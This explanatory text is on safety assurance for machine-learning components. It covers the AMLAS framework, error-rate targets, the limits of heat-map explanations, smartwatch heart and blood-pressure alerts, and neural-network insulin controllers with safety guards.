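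Records of ordinary outputs may be more useful than any heat map. Investigators of the fatal Uber crash in Arizona could follow how the software kept changing its label for the pedestrian. A heat map might have helped explain why, but explanation methods can help with only the first of the four levels of failure that Fraunhofer IKS (2022) lists, drawing on the official investigation. The system did not correctly detect the pedestrian, the safety driver did not notice that the system was failing, the company had inadequate processes and did not supervise the driver, and the authorities had not regulated who was accountable for the safety of automated driving.

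### An assurance case in six stages

Heat maps, monitors and test results do not add up to a safety argument until someone states what each is supposed to prove. AMLAS, the University of York's framework for assurance cases about learned components, provides a structure for this. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages and supply a template for the argument at each. One of their running examples is a car's pedestrian detector, for which the argument would look roughly like this:

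| Stage | What the developers have to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The detector's task follows from the car's safety requirements |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable targets for the model capture that task |
| 3. Data | The images cover the conditions in which the car will drive |
| 4. Model learning | The network and its training suit the targets |
| 5. Verification | The finished model meets the targets on separate data |
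| 6. Deployment | The detector still works as part of the car |

At the first stage, the task is to identify and correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. The argument assumes this is the right task. The safety case for the whole car must justify that choice and specify how much risk is acceptable.

In the second stage, developers set numerical targets for the task. Examples in the guidance include locating a feature to within 5 pixels and detecting whether a person is present, in any pose and across a defined range of lighting, with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Choosing these numbers is probably the hardest step to justify. If people appear in only 5 percent of the images, a detector that never reports anyone has an accuracy of 0.95 and meets the target. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure and require developers to validate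 the targets, usually through expert review or simulation.

For the third stage, the developers might require images from a camera mounted as it will be on the car, taken in sunlight, under cloud, by headlights and under street lamps. They also need a labelling rule, such as marking the part of each pedestrian closest to the road. Labels can matter as much as the model. In a medical study cited in the guidance, a model's errors fell by 30 percent when researchers replaced a majority vote of three eye specialists with labels that the same specialists had settled by adjudication.

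The developers use two sets of images to build the model and keep a third for verification. Some requirements can be verified only once the model is in the car. For instance, the time it takes to detect a pedestrian depends on the hardware, so testing the model alone cannot show that the detector meets its deadline.

If verification fails, the developers go back to the training, the data or even the requirements. AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, so it fits a locked detector better than a model that keeps adapting. Thales Alenia Space (2025), a satellite maker, has worked on aligning AMLAS with European space standards.

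### From a system target to an error rate

AMLAS takes the acceptable risk as given. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose a way to derive a numerical requirement for the model from that risk. They first search systematically for hazards, then draw a fault tree for each one, which is a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause it. To judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, they suggest comparing the system with a human or a system without AI.

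As an invented example, suppose an underwater vehicle may collide with something in at most one mission in 100,000. It meets an obstacle in one mission out of ten. A collision then requires the camera's model to misclassify the obstacle and a backup sonar to miss it too, which the sonar does once in 100 encounters. If p is the model's allowed error rate per encounter:

0.1 × p × 0.01 = 0.00001

If the two sensors fail independently, p has to be 0.01, or one error in 100 encounters. If the sonar also misses half of the obstacles that the model gets wrong, p has to be 0.0002, which is 50 times stricter. How reliable the model must be therefore depends heavily on evidence about the sonar.

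The team then estimates the model's actual error rate for a random input from real use. This requires an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs. With invented figures for three conditions, and treating each encounter as one input:

| Condition | Share of inputs | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Murky water | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
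| Strong glare | 1% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.57% |

The model meets the 1 percent target. If glare rises to 5 percent of inputs and clear water falls to 86 percent, the total rises to about 1.8 percent and the model misses the target, even though the model itself has not changed. Anyone who measures the new shares can therefore use the operational profile to calculate the effect of this kind of distribution shift.

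Dong and colleagues estimate the error rates using robustness tests as well as ordinary test images. They estimate what proportion of the small variations around an input the model misclassifies, whereas the ACAS Xu proofs ruled out any violation. They accept some misclassification because every practical application accepts some risk and perfect robustness is rarely achievable. They tried the approach on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. They concede that there are no definitive answers yet on how to derive such requirements. Nobody can list everything a camera might see, so the profile is itself an estimate. Successive images are also not independent, as with the nine frames in the Fraunhofer study.

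### Heat maps that fail a basic test

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test for heat maps, in which they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that reflects how the network classifies images should change drastically. Maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed when the upper layers were random. These maps mostly traced the outlines of objects, as an ordinary edge filter does, and a person who sees a neatly outlined dog easily concludes that the network relied on the right features.

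Other methods, such as Grad-CAM, passed. Engineers can use the test to discard bad methods, but passing it does not show that a map is right. The grey-patch method responds to the model's weights, but the score may fall just because a person with a grey square on the chest is an unfamiliar input. Engineers can check a heat map against new photographs before release, but a patient who sees an explanation on a watch cannot make that check.

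The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and instead use inherently interpretable models, whose actual reasoning a person can follow. A separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it. Her case is strongest for data with a few meaningful variables, such as age or blood pressure, where a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a neural network. Interpretable models are harder to build for camera images. Prototype networks classify an image by comparing its parts with examples from training, such as a particular leg or wheel. This makes their reasoning easier to follow, but the networks still learn their own measure of similarity, and two patches they match may look quite different to a person.

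Interpretable models may be more practical for checking other models for errors. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review, suggests that a random forest could use information about the surroundings to detect perception errors. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. Each tree is readable, but a vote among hundreds is not much easier to follow than a small neural network.

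A guard can also make an explanation unnecessary. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* describes a system in which a neural network estimates where the free track lies in a camera image and a conventional program checks the estimate. The program checks that the two lines marking the rails are 1,435 millimetres apart, the standard width between rails, and that they curve and slope no more than real track can. It then calculates the distance to the end of the checked path. For safety, this distance must always be shorter than the length of track that is actually free.

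CLEARSY (2026) trained the network on only 650 images from a train-simulation game and reached about 90 percent accuracy. That accuracy would be far too low for a detector responsible for safety, but here a proposal that fails the check only makes the train stop unnecessarily. The safety argument depends on the checking program and on the assumption that an obstacle always interrupts the visible rails, which might not be true of a low object lying between them.

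### Assurance cases that justify a decision already made

The people who write an assurance case usually want the product approved, and they choose the evidence. For example, the safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft missed the dangers that led one to catch fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who wrote the case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway". People writing a case for a learned model have even more freedom, since they can choose the test images and the measure of accuracy.

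AMLAS addresses part of this problem by having developers build the argument alongside the model, when a bad result can still change the design. It also requires them to write down assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties, so critics have specific points to challenge. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from Britain's defence laboratory, advises that teams that have found no negative evidence "probably haven't looked hard enough".

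An argument can also expose risks that accuracy figures leave out. *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* (Casey, Naik and colleagues, 2025) uses one to assess a model that monitors data from a robotic arm in human spaceflight. It considers missed faults, false alarms and the possibility that operators who trust the model will become complacent.

A determined company can still write a flattering case, so someone else has to test its claims. The certification company TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) includes statistical tests on independent data in its framework for assessing AI. For the pedestrian detector, an assessor could collect new images at crossings the developers have never seen and refuse approval if the detector misses too many people.

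## A watch that warns of heart trouble

The wearer of a smartwatch has to decide whether to believe a single warning about their own heart, whereas an assessor can test a pedestrian detector on hundreds of new images before approving it. The watch gives no treatment, so any harm comes from what the wearer does, such as having needless tests or skipping a check-up because no warning has appeared. A warning's value depends on how accurate the software is and how common the condition is among wearers.

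### A pulse measured with light

A smartwatch shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the wrist, and blood absorbs light, so the reflected signal dips once per beat. Engineers call this method photoplethysmography, or PPG. Software measures the time between dips. A steady heart might produce intervals of 800, 810, 790 and 800 milliseconds. In atrial fibrillation, the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting in rhythm, and the intervals might be 620, 940, 710 and 1,080 milliseconds. The condition raises the risk of stroke, but it often comes and goes, and many people who have it notice no symptoms.

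Extra beats and harmless variation can also make a pulse irregular, so doctors confirm atrial fibrillation with an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity.

Watches limit false alarms by requiring the irregularity to last. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule that the Apple Watch used in a large study published in 2019. The watch analysed one minute of signal every two hours. After an irregular sample it took one every 15 minutes, and it alerted the wearer if five out of six were irregular. An unbroken episode had to last at least an hour and a quarter to trigger an alert. *Reconsideration on evaluation of machine learning models in continuous monitoring using wearables* (2023) reports that Fitbit's rule required 11 irregular recordings in a row. Each lasted five minutes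 and began two and a half minutes after the previous one, so the recordings covered half an hour. Both rules ignore a few odd beats but can miss short episodes.

### Movement, fit and unusable recordings

An arm that swings 90 times a minute disturbs the signal at the same frequency as a pulse of 90, so a simple filter cannot separate the two. *From Biosignals to Bedside* (Oloko-Oba, Esenogho and Aruleba, 2026), a review of machine learning on wearables, reports that small shifts in the sensor's position, changes in its pressure on the skin and stray light also distort the reading. Skin tone affects the reading too, because melanin absorbs some of the sensor's light before it reaches the blood vessels.

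Watches therefore check the signal before they analyse it. In the large Apple, Fitbit and Huawei studies, the watches took readings only when the wearer was still, so an episode during a brisk walk could go unrecorded. Oloko-Oba and colleagues warn that a crude check may reject a recording of atrial fibrillation as corrupted.

Leaving out unusable recordings can make a device look better than it is. Suppose a reference ECG shows atrial fibrillation during 100 quarter-hours. The watch gets a usable signal in 60 of them and flags 57 of those. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, is 95 percent across the usable recordings and 57 percent across all of them. In one validation study that the review discusses, a wrist-worn detector's results changed sharply under worst-case assumptions about the recordings it could not analyse. The reviewers want developers to publish the share of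 unusable recordings and the number of false alerts per day alongside the accuracy.

Developers often cut a long recording into overlapping windows. A common mistake is to divide these windows at random between training and testing, which puts near copies of the training data in the test set and makes the measured accuracy too high. Testing on people whose data was not used in training avoids this. Testing on other devices and in daily life shows whether the result holds outside the laboratory. Even then, the result applies only to the version tested, because a firmware update can change the signal that the model receives.

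### The Apple Heart Study

Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, tested Apple's irregular-pulse notification on people who said they did not have atrial fibrillation. Apple funded the study, which monitored participants for a median of 117 days. After an alert, a participant could have a remote consultation and receive an ECG patch by post, to wear for up to seven days. Most dropped out along the way, as the study's figures and Healio's *Apple Heart Study publication offers further insights on AF detection from wearables* (2019) show:

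| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Enrolled | 419,297 |
| Received an alert | 2,161 (0.52% of those enrolled) |
| Attended the first consultation | 945 |
| Received a patch by post | 658 |
| Returned a patch with usable data | 450 (21% of those alerted) |
| Had atrial fibrillation on the patch | about 153 (34% of usable patches) |

The study is also known for a positive predictive value of 84 percent, which measures something different from the 34 percent, so the two figures don't conflict.

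The 34 percent is the share of patch wearers who had atrial fibrillation at any time while wearing the patch. They put it on an average of 13 days after the alert. Someone whose alert was correct could easily have had a normal rhythm by then, so the figure may well understate how many first alerts were correct.

Some participants received another notification while wearing the patch, and the ECG showed atrial fibrillation at the time of 84 percent of these later alerts (95 percent confidence interval, 76 to 92). The figure for a single irregular one-minute sample was 71 percent. Because these participants had already triggered one alert, they were more likely than the average wearer to have the condition, so the 84 percent is not the chance that a first alert is correct.

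Neither figure measures how many cases the watch missed. MedTech Dive reported that 3,070 of the 293,015 participants who had no alert and completed the final survey said they had since been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. Some may have developed it after they stopped wearing the watch, so the watch may not have missed all of these cases. The researchers could not calculate sensitivity because only people with an alert received a patch.

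*The Ground Truth Trade-Off in Wearable Sensing Studies* (2020), an editorial, suggests collecting reference data from a small portion of participants. That would help, but the condition is rare in such a young group. If one in 500 people without an alert had an episode during the patch week, 5,000 patches would detect about ten cases. The study had no comparison group to show whether alerts prevent strokes, so it cannot support the editorial's other claim, that the 34 percent is enough to show that the feature does more good than harm.

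### What later studies add

The review *Wearable devices in atrial fibrillation* reports a positive predictive value of 98.2 percent in Fitbit's study of 455,699 people and 91.6 percent in Huawei's study of 187,912. A device can have a high positive predictive value and still miss many cases. In the Fitbit study, only 67.6 percent of the people whose patch showed atrial fibrillation had a notification at the time, even though everyone with a patch had received an earlier alert.

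The meta-analysis *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* reports a sensitivity of 94.8 percent for smartwatches, with individual brands ranging from 66 to 99 percent. However, Johnson and colleagues consider sensitivity in everyday use unknown. None of the three large studies compared the devices with continuous monitoring of all participants.

The randomised trial EQUAL tested whether a watch finds cases of atrial fibrillation that ordinary care would miss. The American College of Cardiology's *EQUAL* (2026) describes 437 people in the Netherlands, aged 65 or over and at elevated risk of stroke. Half wore an Apple Watch for at least 12 hours a day over six months, and the others received standard care. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 21 people with a watch (9.6 percent) and 5 without (2.3 percent), according to Particle.news' *Apple Watch Screening Quadruples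 AFib Detection in High-Risk Seniors, EQUAL RCT Finds*. That is one additional diagnosis for about every 14 people who wore a watch, and 57 percent of the cases found by watch caused no symptoms. The trial did not show that the extra diagnoses improved anyone's health.

EQUAL's participants had a median age of 75, while the average participant in the Apple Heart Study was 41. Johnson and colleagues note that many younger people with newly detected atrial fibrillation have such a low risk of stroke that they would not benefit from blood thinners, yet testing them still uses resources. If 0.8 percent of 560 million wearers worldwide received an alert and each wore a patch for seven days, clinics would have to analyse 31 million days of ECG. The researchers expect this to confirm 3.5 million cases, which is hard to reconcile with their report that about a third of returned patches showed the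 condition, a rate that would give about 1.5 million. They think the monitoring would probably do more good for patients whose doctors already have a reason to order it.

### Implanted monitors as a reference

An implanted heart monitor records an ECG from under the skin for months, and strap fit and skin tone do not affect it, so it is a good reference for testing a watch. *WATCH AFib*, a study protocol, describes a planned study that will follow 400 people for six months after a stroke or mini-stroke of unknown cause, comparing smartwatch ECGs with an implanted recorder. Two cardiologists will review the data from both devices. The researchers need 40 cases of atrial fibrillation to estimate the watch's sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points.

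Implanted monitors can also miss rhythms, but a missed rhythm alone does not show that an on-device model failed. The implant's detector may have failed to store the episode, or software on a remote server may have received it and wrongly dismissed it as a false alarm. An investigator needs to know which happened. A server that receives only stored episodes can reduce false alerts, but it cannot recover an episode the implant never saved.

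### A blood-pressure warning without a reading

High blood pressure, or hypertension, is much more common than atrial fibrillation and also tends to go unnoticed. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared an Apple Watch feature that notifies wearers that they may have hypertension but doesn't give them a blood-pressure reading. The FDA treated the software as a medical device rather than a wellness product.

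FDA (2025) and Apple (2025) describe how the watch and iPhone divide the work. About every two hours, if the wearer is sitting still, the watch records 60 seconds of PPG. A deep neural network on the watch extracts a set of features from the recording, and a linear model, essentially a weighted sum, turns them into a risk score, also on the watch. The iPhone then averages the scores from waking hours over 30 days and alerts the wearer if the average exceeds a threshold. The FDA's description includes no server. Leaving the phone at home for an afternoon hardly affects a monthly average, but an urgent alarm should not depend on the phone. Oloko-Oba and colleagues recommend that the wearable itself keep a basic version of any critical alarm.

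Apple trained the network on recordings from more than 86,000 people, without using their blood pressure, so that it learned general patterns in the signal. Apple then trained the linear model with home cuff readings from about 9,800 people. For the final test, 2,229 adults with no diagnosis of hypertension wore a watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure with a cuff. The analysis included the 1,863 who supplied enough usable data.

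The feature alerted 41.2 percent of people with hypertension (its sensitivity), so Apple's claim that it notifies "nearly half" of them is generous. It caught 54 percent of the more severe cases (stage 2) and 30 percent of the milder ones (stage 1). Its specificity, the share of people without hypertension who correctly got no alert, was 92.3 percent. Apple set the threshold to keep false alerts rare, which also lowers the number of cases found. Of the 99 false alerts, 53 went to people whose blood pressure was above normal but below the cut-off for hypertension, and they may benefit from a check too.

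A second study followed people through six 30-day periods spread over two years. Among the 187 without hypertension, 86.4 percent had no false alert. If each person had an independent 92.3 percent chance of avoiding a false alert in each period, only about 62 percent would have avoided one in all six. False alerts thus seem to recur in the same people, just as the Fraunhofer detector kept missing the same crouching worker, so another month of wear adds less information than a new test would.

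According to the regulator's summary, sensitivity was 1.11 times as high in people with the four lighter skin types as in those with the two darkest, after adjustment for age, weight and other factors (confidence interval 0.84 to 1.47). The summary concludes that there is no clinically meaningful difference, but the interval is wide enough that there could be a considerable one.

Exclusions from the analysis add to the uncertainty. In Apple's table, people with the two darkest skin types made up 15.1 percent of those enrolled and 12.2 percent of those analysed, so the analysis left out about a third of them, compared with about 14 percent of other participants. Apple does not say whether weak signals, missing cuff readings or something else caused the difference. The table also implies that the analysis included more women than had enrolled, so at least one of its figures must be wrong.

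The model is locked, but the FDA has approved a plan for changing it. Apple may retrain the model, quantize it or reduce the amount of data it needs before an alert, provided new tests show that the changed model performs no worse than the original. To test the feature on new hardware, participants wear a watch on each wrist and swap the two halfway through the month.

### Ten thousand younger and ten thousand older wearers

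The chance that an alert is correct depends on the base rate, the share of wearers who have the condition to begin with:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The top line counts correct alerts, and the bottom line counts all alerts. For the base rates, University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) draws on an analysis in the medical journal JAMA. Among American adults with no known diagnosis, 14 percent of those under 30 have hypertension and 45 percent of those aged 60 or over. With the FDA's sensitivity and specificity, 10,000 wearers in each group would fare as follows after one 30-day period:

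| | Under 30 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| People with hypertension | 1,400 | 4,500 |
| Correct alerts | 577 | 1,854 |
| False alerts | 662 | 424 |
| People with hypertension who get no alert | 823 | 2,646 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 81% |
| Share of people without an alert who have hypertension | 9% | 34% |

The watch's alerts are right about half the time in younger wearers and four times out of five in older ones. A younger wearer without an alert probably has normal blood pressure, but one in three older wearers without an alert has hypertension. The percentages in the JAMA analysis are almost identical. For all eligible adults together, ConsultantLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance* gives a positive predictive value of 69.1 percent.

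The example applies one sensitivity to everyone, but the feature's performance varies with age. In Apple's test, the adjusted sensitivity was 31 percent lower in people under 60 than in older people, and the specificity was 9 percent higher. If the true sensitivity for people under 30 were 35 percent and the specificity 94 percent, the watch would detect 490 of the 1,400 cases and give 516 false alerts. The share of correct alerts would hardly change, but even more young people with hypertension would get no warning.

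### When the wearer is the supervisor

The JAMA researchers worry that some people with hypertension who get no alert may feel reassured and skip proper screening. American guidelines recommend a blood-pressure check every year from the age of 40. Apple reminds users during set-up that not everyone with hypertension will get a notification. In Japan, Apple must also work with medical societies to make sure that users and health professionals understand the feature, according to the regulator PMDA's *Review Summary* (2026). The same review lists 83 of 1,942 participants for whom the watch had too little data to give a result, including 15 with hypertension. These participants also received no alert, and a wearer who gets none cannot tell whether the software found nothing or had too little data to analyse.

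False alerts can cause anxiety and unnecessary appointments. *An Apple (Watch) a Day*, published in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, cites a 2020 case study in which rhythm notifications led to repeated, fruitless visits to emergency rooms and clinics, though one case study cannot show how common this is. In the Apple Heart Study, 57 percent of the alerted participants who answered a survey had contacted a health professional outside the study, many no doubt for good reason.

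Other people do nothing after an alert. Kakei, Senoo and colleagues (2026), in *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts*, followed 3,820 Japanese adults aged 60 or over with treated hypertension, who used a home blood-pressure monitor with a built-in ECG rather than a watch. Over three months, 1,700 received at least one alert for possible atrial fibrillation, and cardiologists who reviewed the recordings confirmed it in 220. Only 23.5 percent of those alerted went to a clinic because of the alert. After a year, 105 of the 220 had no reported diagnosis, although 44 of the 220 did not return the final questionnaire.

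In the study, 41 percent of people without confirmed atrial fibrillation got at least one false alert, largely because they were tested so often. The instructions called for four recordings a day, or about 360 over the three months. If false alerts were independent, one in roughly 680 recordings would be enough to produce that share. Kakei and colleagues accept that ignoring a single alert may be reasonable when 87 percent of alerted people have no confirmed case. Participants were more than twice as likely to visit a clinic if alerts appeared on two consecutive days, and about half as likely if they felt no palpitations. Skipping the visit for lack of palpitations is risky because atrial fibrillation often causes no symptoms.

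It would help these wearers to know how often such an alert is right for people their age, how many days of usable data it is based on, and which measurement would confirm or rule out the problem. For blood pressure, that is a cuff reading, ideally taken both at a clinic and at home. Apple's Health app already prompts users to log cuff readings after an alert. An explanation method, such as a heat map showing which beats in the pulse signal raised the score, would help less because the wearer could not judge whether those beats meant anything.

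Many watches can record a short ECG when the wearer touches the case. Johnson and colleagues suggest that after an irregular-pulse alert, the watch should prompt the wearer to record one, analyse it with AI and send it to a clinic only if it shows an abnormal rhythm. This would save clinics from reviewing many normal recordings. But atrial fibrillation can stop before the wearer records the ECG, so a normal result an hour later does not prove the alert was wrong.

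## An insulin pump run by a neural network

An insulin pump can act by itself, whereas a watch leaves the decision to its wearer. In automated insulin delivery, a person with diabetes wears a glucose sensor, a controller and a pump day and night. The controller adjusts the insulin dose every few minutes. Most users have type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood.

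### Sensor, controller and pump

The sensor measures glucose through a thin filament under the skin, typically every five minutes. The pump delivers insulin under the skin through a small tube. The controller links the two and usually works by model predictive control. It uses equations for the wearer's body to forecast glucose under different doses, picks the dose with the best forecast, and repeats the calculation at the next reading.

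Meals are difficult because food can raise glucose faster than insulin lowers it. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* puts the delay in insulin absorption at 30 to 100 minutes. In a hybrid closed loop, the wearer therefore requests a dose before eating, usually after counting the carbohydrates in the meal, and the controller adjusts insulin delivery between meals. A fully closed loop gets no information about meals.

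Too much insulin is usually a more immediate danger than too little. It causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to confusion, seizures and death within hours. Too little insulin raises blood glucose, which does damage mostly over years. A complete lack of insulin is more urgent because it can cause ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood over several hours. Ketoacidosis can also kill, but it usually leaves more time to act than hypoglycaemia does.

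The pump also cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that after an excessive dose, the most a controller can do is switch the pump off. The wearer can eat sugar, but only if they are awake and notice the problem.

### A network that imitates a controller

Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to reproduce the doses of their own predictive controller, much as the ACAS Xu networks reproduce a table of scores. The training data covered about 4.5 million simulated days, or more than 12,000 years, according to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026).

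The team then compared the two controllers in a randomised crossover trial, in which every participant used both, in random order. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes, all of whom already used automated delivery, spent two sessions of 20 hours in a hotel:

| | Neural network | Original controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time in target range (70 to 180 mg/dL) | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.9% | 1.8% |
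| Average glucose | 130.0 mg/dL | 132.3 mg/dL |
| Computing time per dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

When both controllers ran on the same inputs, their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour. That is about 4 percent of the dose for someone who needs 0.8 units per hour between meals.

With five minutes between readings, 8.3 milliseconds is already fast enough. The network's advantage is that a much weaker processor can run it, because it does not search for the best dose by repeated calculation. UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* quotes the researchers' view that this makes the network suitable for pumps and pods. Some experimental systems still run the controller on a phone, including the one in UCSF's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of AIDANET in Children Age 6-13 Years*. A controller inside the pump would keep working if the phone ran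 out of battery.

When a network imitates an existing controller, engineers can compare its output with the controller's on any input they choose, which they can't do with a person detector. But a perfect copy also repeats the original's mistakes. Chen, Paoletti and colleagues (2020), in *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas*, tried to improve on the original. During training, their predictive controller had exact information about the simulated patient's body, while the network learned to choose the same doses from ordinary measurements. In simulation, the network did better than a conventional predictive controller that had to estimate the patient's state.

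### Three hundred hours

Kovatchev's team observed no adverse events, but the trial included only 300 hours of neural control, 20 hours for each of 15 people. By the reasoning behind the three million hours of warehouse testing, the absence of events is compatible with one serious event every 100 hours, or about one every four days per wearer. A fault that caused one severe low per wearer per year would have had about a 3 percent chance of appearing in the trial.

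A supervised hotel stay also leaves out much of what goes wrong at home, such as a stomach bug, a bent tube or a sensor at the end of its life. The simulated days cover far more time but include only the problems programmed into the simulator. Rodrigues and colleagues note that the trial was too small to formally establish that the network is no worse than the original. Kovatchev's team itself raises the "black-box" problem and calls for external safety supervision of such networks.

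### Smaller networks and no meal doses

The same university has since tested AIDANET, a fully closed loop that uses a neural network. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes a version for existing pump hardware that takes up 11 kilobytes instead of about 3,500. Rodrigues and colleagues report that its small automatic doses differed from the larger version's by less than 0.032 units in 99 percent of cases, and did not differ at all when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. At one dose every five minutes, the remaining 1 percent comes to about three doses a day, so a maker would need to know how large those differences can get.

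Six adults used this version for one week and their usual treatment for another. Their glucose was in range 66.4 percent of the time with the network and 63.3 percent with their usual treatment. It was below 70 mg/dL for 1.6 percent of the time (about 23 minutes a day) with the network and 0.9 percent (about 13 minutes) with their usual treatment. Six people are too few to conclude much from either difference.

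A larger trial, *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, followed 34 people aged 14 and over for five days in a hotel and seven at home. Their average glucose was 163.8 mg/dL, compared with 177.9 on their usual hybrid systems, and they went from four meal doses a day to none. Time spent with low glucose was no worse by the trial's criteria. The trial is better evidence of a benefit, but it covers only 408 days of use. Even if no serious event occurred in that time, the true rate could be one per wearer every four and a half months.

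A fully closed loop doesn't require a neural network. *Fully closed-loop systems* reports on 16 adolescents who used open-source software at a residential camp. Their average time in range was between 80 and 83 percent whether or not they announced meals, though they used each mode for only three days.

If the user does not announce meals, the system has to infer them from rising glucose, and a false detection leads to insulin for a meal the user did not eat. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, a neural network detected 83 percent of meals, and about one in six of its detections was wrong. Participants or staff could adjust the dose before the pump delivered it, a check that a fully closed loop at home would not have.

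Rodrigues and colleagues searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and found only seven that tested an AI system for insulin dosing. Some of these systems only advise the user or a doctor. No trial reported an increase in severe hypoglycaemia. They conclude that the systems perform about as well as existing care, but not consistently better. Longer trials are on the way, including one listed by Syfrah in which adults use AIDANET at home for four weeks and announce meals as rarely as possible.

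### A false reading at three in the morning

Automated systems have several safeguards around the controller. Sensor checks reject implausible readings. If the system has no usable reading, the pump reverts to a preset rate, like an ordinary pump. Dose limits cap the amount of insulin the controller can give. Predictive low-glucose suspension stops delivery when the system forecasts that glucose will fall below a threshold.

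Suppose a woman is asleep with a glucose level of 110 mg/dL, which is also her target. Her preset rate is 0.8 units per hour, and one extra unit lowers her glucose by 50. A sensor fault makes the reading jump from 110 to 290 within five minutes. To correct a real 290, the controller would have to give:

(290 − 110) / 50 = 3.6 units

At her true glucose level, that dose could kill her. The sensor check catches this fault easily, because glucose doesn't rise by 36 mg/dL per minute. The system discards the reading, and if the next ones also fail the check, the pump returns to 0.8 units per hour.

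A slow fault is more dangerous. If the reading drifts from 110 to 290 mg/dL over two hours, it rises by 1.5 mg/dL per minute, as it might after a late snack. This passes the sensor check, so the pump does not revert to the preset rate. The forecast for low-glucose suspension starts from the same false reading, so it does not predict low glucose either.

Only the dose limit helps, because it works without an accurate reading. If the system allows at most one extra unit to be active at any time, her glucose falls to about 60 instead of to a deadly level. The limit has to cover all the insulin still active, since a limit on each dose would let the controller give another unit at the next reading.

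If the sensor recovers while her glucose is falling through 80, the pump finally suspends delivery. An hour's suspension withholds 0.8 units, nearly as much as the excess. But because of the absorption delay, most of the benefit comes after the extra unit has begun to act.

The dose limit protects her but undertreats people whose high readings are real. If glucose really is 290, one extra unit lowers it only to 240. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a trial of PEPPER, an adaptive dose adviser, in which safety limits restricted a median of 5 percent of the recommended meal doses.

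Reverting to the preset rate also has a drawback, because the pump then stops responding to glucose. These reversions may not be rare. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, by Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, a system with a conventional controller was in closed-loop mode for a median of 90 percent of the time, which leaves more than two hours a day without automatic control.

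Guards can contain learned models too. In another trial in the review, a neural network made the forecast for low-glucose suspension.

### Retraining behind a guard

Phan and colleagues put a neural insulin controller into a Simplex architecture, like the one on the Pisa rover, and added retraining. The fallback controller gives no insulin at all. The simulated patient consists of three equations:

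change in G = −p₁G − p₂I + p₃

change in I = −kₑI + (kₐ/V)x

change in x = −kₐx + u

G is the patient's glucose relative to a target of about 140 mg/dL, I is the insulin in the blood, x is the insulin under the skin and u is the pump's delivery. The other letters are constants that vary between patients. The pump controls only u, which cannot be negative. When u is zero, insulin already under the skin still enters the blood and lowers glucose.

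The monitor therefore has to look ahead, which the pendulum's monitor did not do. For each dose the network proposes, it simulates giving the dose and then setting u to zero until glucose begins to rise again. If the simulated glucose falls below 72 mg/dL, switching the pump off after that dose would be too late, so the monitor rejects the dose and hands control to the fallback.

While the fallback controls the pump, the network keeps proposing doses that the pump does not deliver. The software simulates the effect of each dose, scores the result and retrains the network on it. The score penalizes low glucose more than high glucose because too much insulin is more dangerous than too little. A glucose level of 216 mg/dL, slightly above the safe range, scores −11, while 54 mg/dL, the same distance below it, scores about −31.

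Phan and colleagues found that the network has to train on its own unsafe commands. In a separate test with a simulated pendulum, they replaced every unsafe command during training with a safe one, and networks trained on these replacements later produced unsafe commands in all 1,000 test runs. Networks that trained on their own unsafe commands, with a penalty for each, produced none.

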